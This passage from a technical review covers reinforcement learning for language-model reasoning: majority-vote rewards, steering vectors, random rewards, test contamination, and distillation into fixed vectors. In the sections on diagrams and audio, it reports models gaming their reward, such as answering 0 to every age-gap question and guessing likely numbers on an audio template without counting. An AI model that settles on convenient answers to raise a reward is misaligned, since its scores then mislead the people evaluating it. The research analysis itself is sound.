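Suppose the correct answer is 12, and four of eight rollouts give 12 while no other answer appears more than twice. The vote picks 12, so every rollout gets the same advantage that a reference answer would have given it. Now suppose five rollouts give 10, two give 12 and one gives 14:

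| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 12 (correct) | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 14 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

Because 10 wins the vote, training makes the wrong solutions that end in 10 more likely and the correct ones less likely. The rollout that ends in 14 is also wrong, and it is the only one whose advantage has the right sign.

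The correct answer doesn't need half of the votes, just more than any other answer. Let Δ be the probability that a rollout gives the correct answer minus the probability that it gives the most common wrong one. If Δ is positive, Vakada and colleagues show that with G rollouts and K possible answers

P(wrong label) ≤ (K − 1) exp(−GΔ²/2)

With five possible answers and Δ = 0.3, the bound is 22 percent for 64 rollouts and 1.3 percent for 128. If Δ is negative, more rollouts make the wrong label more likely.

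Without correct answers, a rising reward does not show that the model is improving. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model was trained with its own wrong answers as labels. Its average reward was 149 percent higher than with correct labels, because it already favoured those answers, but its accuracy got worse.

### Labels and full fine-tuning on MATH-500

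Vakada and colleagues trained and tested on the same 500 problems. They compared the two rewards with both biases and full fine-tuning, averaging over three training seeds and using greedy decoding:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.9 | 56.0 |
| Untrained, majority vote over many samples | 73.4 | 65.5 |
| Biases, no labels | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| Biases, correct labels | 75.5 | 77.3 |
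| Full fine-tuning, no labels | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, correct labels | 87.9 | 85.1 |

The biases performed no worse when trained without the labels, although the vote must have been wrong on about a quarter of the problems when Qwen2.5-7B began training. This is probably because a wrong label for one problem favours a particular wrong answer, and a vector that acts on all 500 problems has little capacity to store that answer.

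With full fine-tuning, using correct labels instead of the model's own votes added 10.9 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Vakada and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller on the maths model because its votes were more accurate. Before training, however, voting scored 65.5 percent with the maths model and 73.4 percent with Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests the opposite.

The last row suggests that biases do not always match full training. With correct labels, the biases recovered 70 percent of full fine-tuning's gain on Qwen2.5-7B and 73 percent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without labels, they recovered 99 and 85 percent. So on Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods perform about equally when the reward is noisy, but full fine-tuning does better when the reward is accurate.

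With correct labels, the model received repeated feedback on whether its answers to the test questions were right. Full fine-tuning can use 7.6 billion weights to learn individual answers, so some of the 87.9 percent may come from memorisation. The MATH-500 scores alone can't show whether the fully fine-tuned model learned more mathematics or only memorised more test answers. In the original labelled experiment, which used different problems for training and testing, the vectors recovered 95 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B.

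Testing on new problems helps to separate the two, and Vakada and colleagues tried 4,500 from the same MATH collection. With the label-free biases, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 46.3 to 70.9 percent and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 52.5 to 75.4. For Qwen2.5-7B the gain was 24.6 points, compared with 30.8 on the training problems, so most of the improvement was not specific to those 500 questions. They report no such test for full fine-tuning, where memorisation is the bigger worry.

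They also compared a label-free set of vectors with a labelled set trained on 40,000 DeepScaleR problems. Under identical test conditions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.8 percent on MATH-500 with no vectors, 72.0 with the label-free set and 75.6 with the labelled one. Of the 266 problems the model got wrong without vectors, both sets fixed the same 129, the labelled set alone fixed another 26, and the label-free set alone fixed another 17. If each set had fixed the same number of problems at random, the overlap would have been about 85. The overall cosine similarity between the two sets was only 0.17, so this is another case of rather different vectors having similar effects.

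For Qwen2.5-7B, most of the gain was available without any training. Sampling many answers and taking a vote already scored 73.4 percent, and the trained biases added about 3 points. Their practical advantage is that the model needs only one attempt per problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 14 points over voting, so its training did more than teach it to give the voted answer in one attempt.

### Why an equal-sized LoRA did worse

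Vakada and colleagues also trained a LoRA with 100,352 parameters, using rank 1 on the query matrices of 14 layers. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.3 percent with this LoRA, 7.4 points lower than with the biases. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.8 percent with the LoRA and 79.5 percent with the biases, a difference within noise.

They explain the difference by how much of the full gradient each method can use. Let g be the gradient of the expected reward J with respect to all the parameters w. A small method can only move in some subspace S. If P g is the part of g that lies in S, they call its squared length the accessible gradient energy:

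E = ‖P g‖²

Assume that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then for any step d,

J(w + d) ≥ J(w) + g · d − (L/2)‖d‖²

The small method takes the step d = ηP g, where η is the learning rate. The rest of g is perpendicular to S, so g · P g = ‖P g‖² = E, and the bound becomes

J(w + d) − J(w) ≥ η(1 − Lη/2) E ≥ (η/2) E, for η ≤ 1/L

The number of trainable parameters doesn't appear in the result. If the gradient is (3, 1, 0), training only the first parameter gives an energy of 9, training only the second gives 1, and training only the third gives 0. With η = 0.1, the guaranteed improvements are 0.45, 0.05 and 0, although each choice trains one parameter.

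To test this, they trained a vector at each of nine layers separately and compared the final accuracies with the gradient energies, which they had measured on 16 problems. The energies differed by orders of magnitude. The rank correlation between energy and accuracy was 0.917, where 1 would mean that the layers ranked in the same order on both.

That is a strong correlation for nine points, but it only covers biases. Vakada and colleagues don't report the energy for the LoRA, so the explanation of its poorer score is an extrapolation. The bound also describes one plain gradient step, but they trained for 200 steps with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient. In Cai and colleagues' imitation experiments, the size of the gradient didn't explain which layers worked.

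A simpler explanation may be that the LoRA was in the wrong place. Sinii and colleagues' patching experiments suggest that the queries contribute little to the gain in Qwen, so an equally small LoRA on the feed-forward blocks might do better.

Another method with 100,352 parameters failed in a different way. Like Cai and colleagues' variable-strength vector, it let the push vary from token to token, but it didn't limit the size of the push. Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 73.9 percent but ended at 67.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 12.8 across seeds. Training may have been unstable because the push had no limit.

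### Diagrams and audio

The same procedure worked to some extent on two instruction-tuned Qwen models that take images or sound as input. The tests were AI2D (science diagrams), LogicVista (visual logic puzzles), MathVista (maths problems with pictures) and MMAU (questions about audio clips). Again, each model trained on the test questions without their answers.

| Test | Untrained | Majority vote | Biases | Full fine-tuning |
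|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 73.6 | 76.0 | 78.3 | 80.2 |
| LogicVista | 37.5 | 40.9 | 43.4 | 46.1 |
| MathVista | 61.6 | 64.7 | 65.4 | 62.6 |
| MMAU | 57.4 | 60.5 | 60.9 | 61.9 |

The gains are much smaller than on MATH-500, and on MathVista and MMAU the biases barely beat voting. Vakada and colleagues checked where the gains came from and found that some had little to do with reasoning. On AI2D, the program that reads the answers failed less often after training, so part of the improvement came from formatting. The gain on LogicVista was more convincing. In the run they examined, 77 of its 448 answers changed from wrong to right and 47 from right to wrong, and no single cause explained the changes.

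The majority answer was wrong on most of MathVista's 49 questions about the age gap between two people in a photograph. The untrained model mostly replied that it couldn't tell. After training, it answered 0 to all 49 and was right once. This hardly affected the total score, but it shows how the reward can lead a model to settle on one convenient answer.

On MMAU the problem is more serious. Of the 1,000 questions, 153 use a single template, which asks how many words contain a certain kind of stressed or unstressed sound. Accuracy rose from 40.5 to 55.6 percent on these questions, but by only 1.4 points on the other 847. In one response, the model listed three words and then answered "five". It had probably learned which numbers tend to be right for this template. Vakada and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated an audio improvement outside this template.

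### Random and wrong rewards

A majority vote still contains a good deal of information about the correct answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried rewards that contain much less. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR and measured the gain on MATH-500, starting from 49.4 percent:

| A rollout earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
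| It matches the majority answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains a boxed answer | 13.8 |

These results did not carry over to most other models. With random or wrong rewards, Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed about the same or got worse. Shao and colleagues also ran test-time reinforcement learning with majority votes on ten models, and it worked consistently on Qwen but seldom on the others. Vakada and colleagues used only Qwen models, so their label-free result may not hold for others. However, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that such rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle.

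Shao and colleagues trace much of the Qwen gain to the model writing code more often. Before training, 65 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions contained Python code, which the model could not run. Solutions with code were right 61 percent of the time, and the rest 28 percent. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to about 95 percent. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this increase would have added about 10 points, or nearly half of the gain. Starting the original model's answers with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15.0 points.

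Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92 percent of its solutions, and was right 40 percent of the time with code and 62 percent without. If it always used ordinary language and were right 62 percent of the time, its score would rise by 20 points. A constant vector could encode a switch to ordinary language, so that switch may account for much of the 30.8 points that Vakada and colleagues gained on this model. They don't report how often the model wrote code.

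It is harder to explain how rewards assigned by coin toss could improve the model. The reward doesn't depend on the solution, so the expected advantage of every solution is zero, and so is the expected policy gradient. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's clipping rule. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20 percent, GRPO ignores further upward pushes, and once it has fallen by more than 20 percent, GRPO ignores further downward ones. A token that starts at 50 percent can reach either limit, but one that starts at 85 percent can reach only the lower limit, because 1.2 × 0.85 is more than 1. Past the lower limit only upward pushes count, so random rewards tend to make likely tokens even more likely. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, some runs improved and others got worse.

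Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. In their runs on the same model, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also calculate that the clipping correction is at least 17 times smaller than the ordinary random update. This calculation doesn't settle the question, because random updates partly cancel while a consistent bias adds up. Over n steps the random part grows roughly as √n and the bias as n, so a bias 17 times smaller could catch up after about 17², or 289, steps, which is about the length of Shao and colleagues' main runs. The experiments without clipping are better evidence against the clipping explanation.

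Chen and colleagues propose instead that stronger models benefit more from random rewards because these rewards do less damage when most rollouts are correct. In their formula, however, the expected damage equals the useful signal that correct rewards would have provided, so the signal is zero on average, however strong the model is. The formula can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

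### Test questions that Qwen had already seen

A different explanation is that Qwen had memorised the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems completed exactly:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
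|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME24 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME25 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but only 2.0 percent of the truncated problems from LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model. It had very likely seen the MATH-500 problems before. The 4,500 problems in Vakada and colleagues' transfer test come from the same public collection as MATH-500. The vectors were not trained on these problems, but Qwen may well have seen them in pretraining.

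Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions of 5 or 10 steps that could not have been in any model's training data. On these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards gave unstable and at best slight gains. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME25 partly fit this conclusion, because weak and spurious rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points, while random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME24.

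But the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in format and scoring. They are bare calculations with long decimal answers, and the reward gave partial credit for close answers. A better choice of method or style may help less on them. Even if the model saw a problem in pretraining, that doesn't show that training improved its score by helping it recall the problem.

Part of the gain comes from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat template. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training mostly brought the MATH-500 score back up to what the untrained model gets with greedy decoding and no template. Other changes to the prompt also help. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, a single worked example in the prompt raised this model's score from 51.0 to 75.4 percent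 with no training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao and colleagues, reports a gain of about 19 points from a prompt of meaningless placeholder text.

### Random rewards on new problems

Later work has not settled the dispute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account and looks for the layers responsible. However, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and a real improvement would meet the same criterion. Chen and colleagues argue against contamination because random rewards also helped a Llama model distilled from R1, raising its MATH-500 score from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps. But they acknowledge that the Llama base model and R1 both show signs of contamination on that test.

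Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that random rewards can help without contamination, in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They generated new grade-school arithmetic problems and trained checkpoints of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its development. At the end of ordinary pretraining, the model solved 2.5 percent of the problems. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. The next checkpoint, taken after another 5 billion tokens of a more selective mixture with more task-focused text, started at 13.5 percent. Random rewards added 26.8 points on average, and four of eight runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent.

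The effect is unreliable. Over the twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. These averages are a fairer measure than the best run out of many, which Mao and colleagues often highlight, because choosing the best run requires the correct answers that the reward was not supposed to use.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The model started at 20.5 percent on real problems, and its best run with random rewards reached 68.5 percent. When they removed the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The training questions contained no mathematics and the rewards carried no information, so the successful runs must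 have improved how the model used something it had already learned. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have become more reliable at producing answers.

The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a control in experiments of this kind. Vakada and colleagues report no such control for their biases, so it is unclear how much of their gain depends on the vote. When Shao and colleagues trained all the weights of the same two models, the effect of random rewards differed between them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 27.1 with majority votes. Qwen2.5-7B improved clearly with every reward they tried except the random one.

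## Copying a model trained with reinforcement learning into fixed vectors

When vectors trained on a reward fall short, the cause may be the vectors or the reward. Cai and colleagues removed the reward from the comparison by using distillation, in which they trained vectors to imitate models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

A student model learns from the example of a teacher model. Each teacher was the student's starting model after training with GRPO or a variant called DAPO, so the two differed only by what reinforcement learning had changed. The student's weights stayed frozen, and it had one trainable vector at the output of each of layers 5 to 20. In Qwen3-4B, where d = 2,560, that comes to 16 × 2,560 = 40,960 trainable parameters, or about one for every 100,000 parameters in the model. The experiments covered five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks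 in maths, science, programming and following instructions.

### Two ways to imitate a teacher

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solutions. Let π(y_t) be the probability that the student gives to token t of its solution, given the problem and the earlier tokens, and let π*(y_t) be the teacher's probability for the same token. Training minimises

E[ Σ_t ( log π(y_t) − log π*(y_t) ) ]

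To do so, Cai and colleagues move the vectors in the direction

E[ Σ_t a_t ∇ log π(y_t) ], with a_t = log π*(y_t) − log π(y_t)

This is the policy gradient with a separate advantage for each token, and it doesn't require checking the answer. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.3, the advantage is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −0.69. The formula is an approximation because it leaves out how a token affects later differences between the student's and teacher's probabilities.

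In off-policy distillation, the teacher generates solutions in advance and the student learns to predict them through ordinary supervised training, which minimises −E[ Σ_t log π(y_t) ] over the teacher's text. The training data has no examples of how the teacher would continue from one of the student's own mistakes.

### How much of the gain the vectors recover

With on-policy distillation, one vector per layer recovered over 85 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks. LoRA and full training did somewhat better than the vectors and about as well as each other. These scores come from the training problems. The off-policy results are stronger evidence because Cai and colleagues measured them on separate test problems, where the vectors recovered a similarly high share of the gain.

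The off-policy result is also relevant to Morris and colleagues' finding that supervised training does badly with very few parameters. Their 13-parameter model learned from human-written solutions, while these students learned from text generated by a closely related model. The result is consistent with unfamiliar text being part of the problem, although the students' 40,960 parameters can also store far more than 13.

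All five starting models had learned to reason at length before the experiment. The Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode for long reasoning, which Cai and colleagues switched off for both students and teachers. The teachers could write up to 20,480 tokens during reinforcement learning, so part of what they learned may have been to reason at length with the mode off. A vector that copies such a teacher may largely be restoring behavior the model had already learned. This doubt doesn't apply to the two models distilled from R1, which kept their thinking mode on.

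### Teachers that fixed vectors can't copy

The vectors did much worse with teachers that had not been through reinforcement learning, and some of those runs collapsed. Cai and colleagues also compared full training, LoRA and the vectors on text at three distances from the student's own, including solutions written by larger models such as Qwen3-32B and R1. All three methods performed about equally when the distance was small. When it was large, the more flexible methods did better, with full training first, LoRA second and the vectors last.

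The paper's theory suggests why. For each piece of text x, let Δ(x) be the shift in the residual stream that would best reproduce the teacher's next-token probabilities. If the shifts are small, and a given shift affects the output equally everywhere, then the best fixed vector is the average shift μ. The fraction of the needed change that it supplies is

ρ = ‖μ‖² / ( ‖μ‖² + E‖Δ(x) − μ‖² )

with lengths measured by their effect on the output. Suppose half of the tokens need the shift (3, 1) and the other half need (3, −1). The average is (3, 0), and ρ is 9/10. If they need (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, the average is (1, 0), and ρ is only 1/10.

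Doubling every shift leaves ρ unchanged, so a fixed vector fails only when different contexts need different shifts, not simply because the teacher is far away. Matching a teacher with a different training history probably requires more shifts that vary with context. The formula describes the match to the teacher's probabilities, not accuracy, so recovering 85 percent of the accuracy gain doesn't mean that ρ is 0.85.

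### Gated vectors near the output

Depth was the other limit. Near the output, fixed vectors got worse, and gated vectors, whose strength depends on the current token, did better.

The last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues studied is useful mostly at the first word, so a gate could help by turning it off afterwards. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the gate also brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Using more gated directions helped further, and with 16 the score approached that of full training.

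The constant-strength control had as many parameters as the gated vector but didn't reproduce the improvement. This is unsurprising, since a constant times a fixed vector is another fixed vector, regardless of how many parameters produce it. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the gate helped only by making training easier, and it supports the view that late layers need an adjustment that varies with the input.

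### Eight perpendicular sets of vectors

Cai and colleagues trained eight perpendicular sets of vectors on the science test. Accuracy fell only a little, from 67.5 percent with the first set to 62.0 percent with the eighth. Only one set was active at a time, so none relied on the others. In larger models, the later sets stayed closer to the first in accuracy.

Sinii and colleagues had less success with perpendicular vectors at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where none matched the original. Both studies found that the first direction worked best, and they differ only in how much worse the later ones were. One likely reason is that Sinii and colleagues steered a single layer, while Cai and colleagues steered 16 at once and compared vectors only within a layer. A new vector at layer 9 could therefore reproduce the effect of an old one at layer 8. Cai and colleagues also trained with feedback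 on every token instead of one reward per solution. Repeating their sequence at a single layer would help to show which difference matters.

It is tempting to conclude that the gain from reinforcement learning has at least eight dimensions, but Cai and colleagues show why this doesn't follow. Suppose every token needs the same shift, (1, 0), and a vector that misses it by (e₁, e₂) causes an error of

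2e₁² + 2e₁e₂ + e₂²

With no vector, the miss is (−1, 0) and the error is 2. Adding (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the needed shift, changes the miss to (−1, 1) and cuts the error to 1. The perpendicular vector halves the error, even though the teacher's change has only one dimension, because the two directions have overlapping effects on the output.

The sets appeared in a fairly reproducible order. When Cai and colleagues replaced the fully fine-tuned teacher with one trained using LoRA, or switched between the two kinds of distillation, each new set resembled the old set in the same position more than it resembled the others.

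They also trained separate teachers on physics, chemistry, materials science and biology. Transfer between two topics was better when their vectors pointed in more similar directions, and a linear fit on this similarity explained 91 percent of the variation in transfer. The fit used six of the twelve possible pairs. Similarity is also the same whichever topic comes first, so it can't explain why one topic might help another more than the other helps it.

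### Directions in which activations vary little

A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Cai and colleagues took the top 10 percent of these directions at each layer, which would be 256 of the 2,560 in Qwen3-4B. The trained vectors had 1 to 2 percent of their squared length in this principal subspace, compared with the roughly 10 percent expected of a random vector.

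When Cai and colleagues confined the vectors to the top 30 percent of directions by variance, accuracy barely improved, so the vectors seem to depend on the low-variance directions. But the original measurement can miss changes that cancel out across tokens, a weakness acknowledged in the paper's appendix. If half of the tokens need the shift (5, 1) and the other half need (−5, 1), the average is (0, 1). A fixed vector would then have no component in the first direction, even though most of the needed change lies there.

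Cai and colleagues therefore also measured ordinary reinforcement learning, where every token's activations can shift differently. They ran the model in training and the frozen original on the same text, took the difference Δ at every token, and computed

intrusion = Σ ‖PΔ‖² / Σ ‖Δ‖²

where PΔ is the part of Δ in the principal subspace. Summing squared lengths keeps opposite shifts from cancelling. During stable training, intrusion stayed well below 10 percent, so the pattern is not just a result of averaging. In runs that later collapsed, it became erratic before the score visibly fell, and then rose as the score dropped.

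They turned this into a method for stabilising training, called Alpha-Stabler. The first 50 updates proceed normally while it records the original model's principal subspace and the usual range of intrusion at three depths. It then checks intrusion every third update. If a smoothed average stays above its usual range for three checks in a row, the method starts to remove the principal-subspace part of the gradient as it passes back through that layer:

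g′ = g − Pg

With this method, training stayed stable for 2,000 steps. Starting the correction late worked less well. Removing random or low-variance directions helped little, which is good evidence that gradients in the principal subspace contribute to the collapse.

It is less clear how often this problem arises in practice. The score curves in the paper's appendix come from runs with learning rates of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, while the standard rates for reinforcement learning were 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA. Some of the collapses may come from learning rates that were too high. Removing part of the gradient is also not guaranteed to keep the activations out of the same subspace, because the weights connect gradients and activations in complicated ways.

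### How simple the weight changes are

If fixed vectors can copy most of what reinforcement learning does, its changes to the weights may also be simple. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtracted the original weights from the trained ones and used SVD to break the change in each weight matrix into pieces. They kept only the strongest piece, σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ, scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the original model. For an input u, this piece adds (u · p₁)σ₁q₁ to the matrix's output, so it acts like a steering vector along q₁ whose strength depends on the input.

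On average, these rank-1 models reached about 99 percent of the fully trained models' accuracy, though their share of the gain from training can be smaller. For example, if training raised a score from 75 to 80 percent and the rank-1 model scored 79.2 percent, it would have 99 percent of the accuracy but only 84 percent of the gain. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed many more pieces.

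Weaker pieces also helped when added alone, but less than the first, much like the later perpendicular vectors. The first piece changed almost linearly during training, so the researchers could extrapolate from early checkpoints, cutting training time by a factor of up to 2.5 while keeping over 96 percent of the final accuracy.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning and related methods changed only about 5 to 30 percent of the weights across ten models, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning changed at least 85 percent. When they repeated the training but froze the weights that had not changed, they got nearly the same model. In one case the retrained model scored 72.2 percent on MATH-500, against 69.8 percent for the original run.

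They attribute this sparsity mainly to training on text the model itself was likely to write. Supervised training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own correct solutions left 91 percent of the weights unchanged, even without reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a format with only about three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), rounding erases any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a typical update moves the weight by about 0.000001, so it could take about 80 steps in the same direction to change the stored value.

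*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured sparsity in a way that allows for this rounding and found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changes fewer stored weights than supervised fine-tuning, and that the number of changed weights grows as training continues.

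Rounding doesn't explain which weights change, however. Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods, and the changed weights overlapped more than they would by chance. The weights most involved in each matrix's strongest SVD directions were also less likely to change. This resembles the activation result, although the strongest directions of a weight matrix aren't necessarily the ones in which activations vary most.

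Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the weight changes were almost full rank, at over 99 percent of the maximum, which seems to contradict the rank-1 result. But rank counts every piece of the SVD, however small, so a change can have full rank and still get nearly all its effect from one piece. Rounding can even create the extra rank. Take a rank-1 change and set its smallest entry to zero:

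| Rank-1 change | After rounding |
|---|---|
| 1, 0.1 | 1, 0.1 |
| 0.1, 0.01 | 0.1, 0 |

Before rounding, the second row is a tenth of the first. After rounding, neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank rises from 1 to 2 even though the change is almost the same.

### Image and video generators

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) tested fixed vectors on image-generating models in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. These models start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Reinforcement learning can teach them to spell requested words correctly, place the right objects or make images that people prefer. These tasks seem hard for a fixed vector because they all depend on the prompt.

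Meral and colleagues froze the original generators and trained vectors to match the outputs of eight publicly available versions that had been through reinforcement learning. The vectors differ between layers, between text and image tokens, and between early and late steps, but they are the same for every prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they have 288,768 parameters, against 18.8 million in the LoRA they copy. The researchers also tried the cheaper method of adding the average difference in activations. Six of the eight results are below:

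| Model | Reward | Share of the gain: average difference | Share of the gain: trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Predicted human preference (PickScore) | 61% | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct spelling | 22% | 94% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct objects and layout | 12% | 96% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Predicted human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79% | 96% |
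| Wan2.1 (video) | Predicted human preference (HPSv3) | 59% | 112% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Rule-based score on visual tasks | 61% | 90% |

The averages did much worse on spelling and layout, so a good fixed vector may exist even when subtracting activations gives a poor result. A LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors was no better at copying these models, but it was better at copying models trained with supervision to draw new people or objects. For six invented people, the vectors recovered only 68 to 83 percent of the gain. Here too, fixed vectors were better at copying models trained with reinforcement learning than models trained with supervision.

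Attention can make a constant shift affect each part of an image differently. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, image tokens attend to both text and image tokens. If an image token's attention weights on the text sum to m, and every text value shifts by δ, the token's attention output shifts by mδ. The shift is therefore five times as large in a region with m = 0.5 as in one with m = 0.1. Shifting the text keys also changes m, by an amount that depends on the image token.

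Meral and colleagues tested this route by replacing the text keys and values that image tokens attend to with those from the unsteered model. This left only 21 percent of the vectors' spelling gain and 26 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning, so both gains depend heavily on the information image tokens get from the text.

They then trained the vectors by reinforcement learning, starting from zero with no teacher. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors reached 104.6 percent of the tuned model's gain on spelling and 103.6 percent on PickScore. So, at least for these two rewards, the vectors fell short in the copying experiment because of the copying.

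Both tuned models were LoRAs, so the result doesn't show that vectors can beat full fine-tuning. On PickScore, the vectors gained about 1.62 points and the LoRA gained 1.56, but that LoRA was trained with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Another LoRA trained without the penalty gained 1.69. In a comparison, 25 raters preferred images made with these vectors to the original model's images 62 to 65 percent of the time. They had no clear preference between the vectors' images and the tuned models' images.

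## Reasoning directions already present in base models

The vectors described so far came from training on a reward or on a tuned model's outputs. If the elicitation claim is right, researchers should also be able to find useful directions in the model before reinforcement learning.

### A backtracking direction that the base model doesn't act on

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that causes backtracking, where a model stops partway through a solution and tries another approach, often after writing "Wait". They compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model, which doesn't backtrack, with a version distilled from R1, which does.

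The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. The researchers then ran the base model over the same text and recorded its residual stream at layer 10. Their vector is a difference between two averages:

v = (mean stream shortly before backtracking) − (mean stream over all sampled positions)

"Shortly before" means about 8 to 13 tokens ahead of the backtracking sentence, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

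Adding this vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A vector computed from the distilled model's own activations worked about as well, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74. But neither vector made the base model backtrack.

The vector doesn't simply push towards the word "Wait". Under the logit lens, the layer-10 vector from the base model didn't promote "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did promote those words but steered less well, and Cai and colleagues found the same with their trained vectors.

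Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that comes before backtracking, and that training connected this representation to the behaviour. This is plausible, since signs that a writer is about to reconsider help a model predict the next words. In a summary of the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues report inconclusive results from tests of whether the direction represents uncertainty.

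A model can contain a direction that its later layers don't use. Suppose v has length 1, and the later layers raise the logit of "Wait" by k(v · h). If k is 0.5 in the distilled model and 0 in the base model, adding 4v raises the logit by 2 in the distilled model and has no effect in the base model. Both models have the direction, but the base model lacks the connection k, and adding more of v can't supply it because k is in the weights. On this account, training added the connection but built on a direction that was already there.

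Alternatively, the base model might respond to the vector but start from such a low probability of "Wait" that the word still almost never appears. Ward and colleagues counted words in the generated text, which can't distinguish a missing connection from a small effect. Comparing the probability of "Wait" with and without the vector would distinguish the two.

The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking. It is often present where the model doesn't backtrack and sometimes missing where it does, so it is probably one of several triggers. The experiment covered one pair of models and measured how often the model backtracked, not whether its answers improved.

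### Sorting reasoning steps into categories

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that a model learns most of its reasoning steps in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it when to use them. They tested this with a hybrid in which a base model writes the solution and a reasoning model chooses when to steer it.

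They first needed a list of reasoning steps, which they got from a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that approximates a vector x as a sum of a few directions from a learned list:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible.

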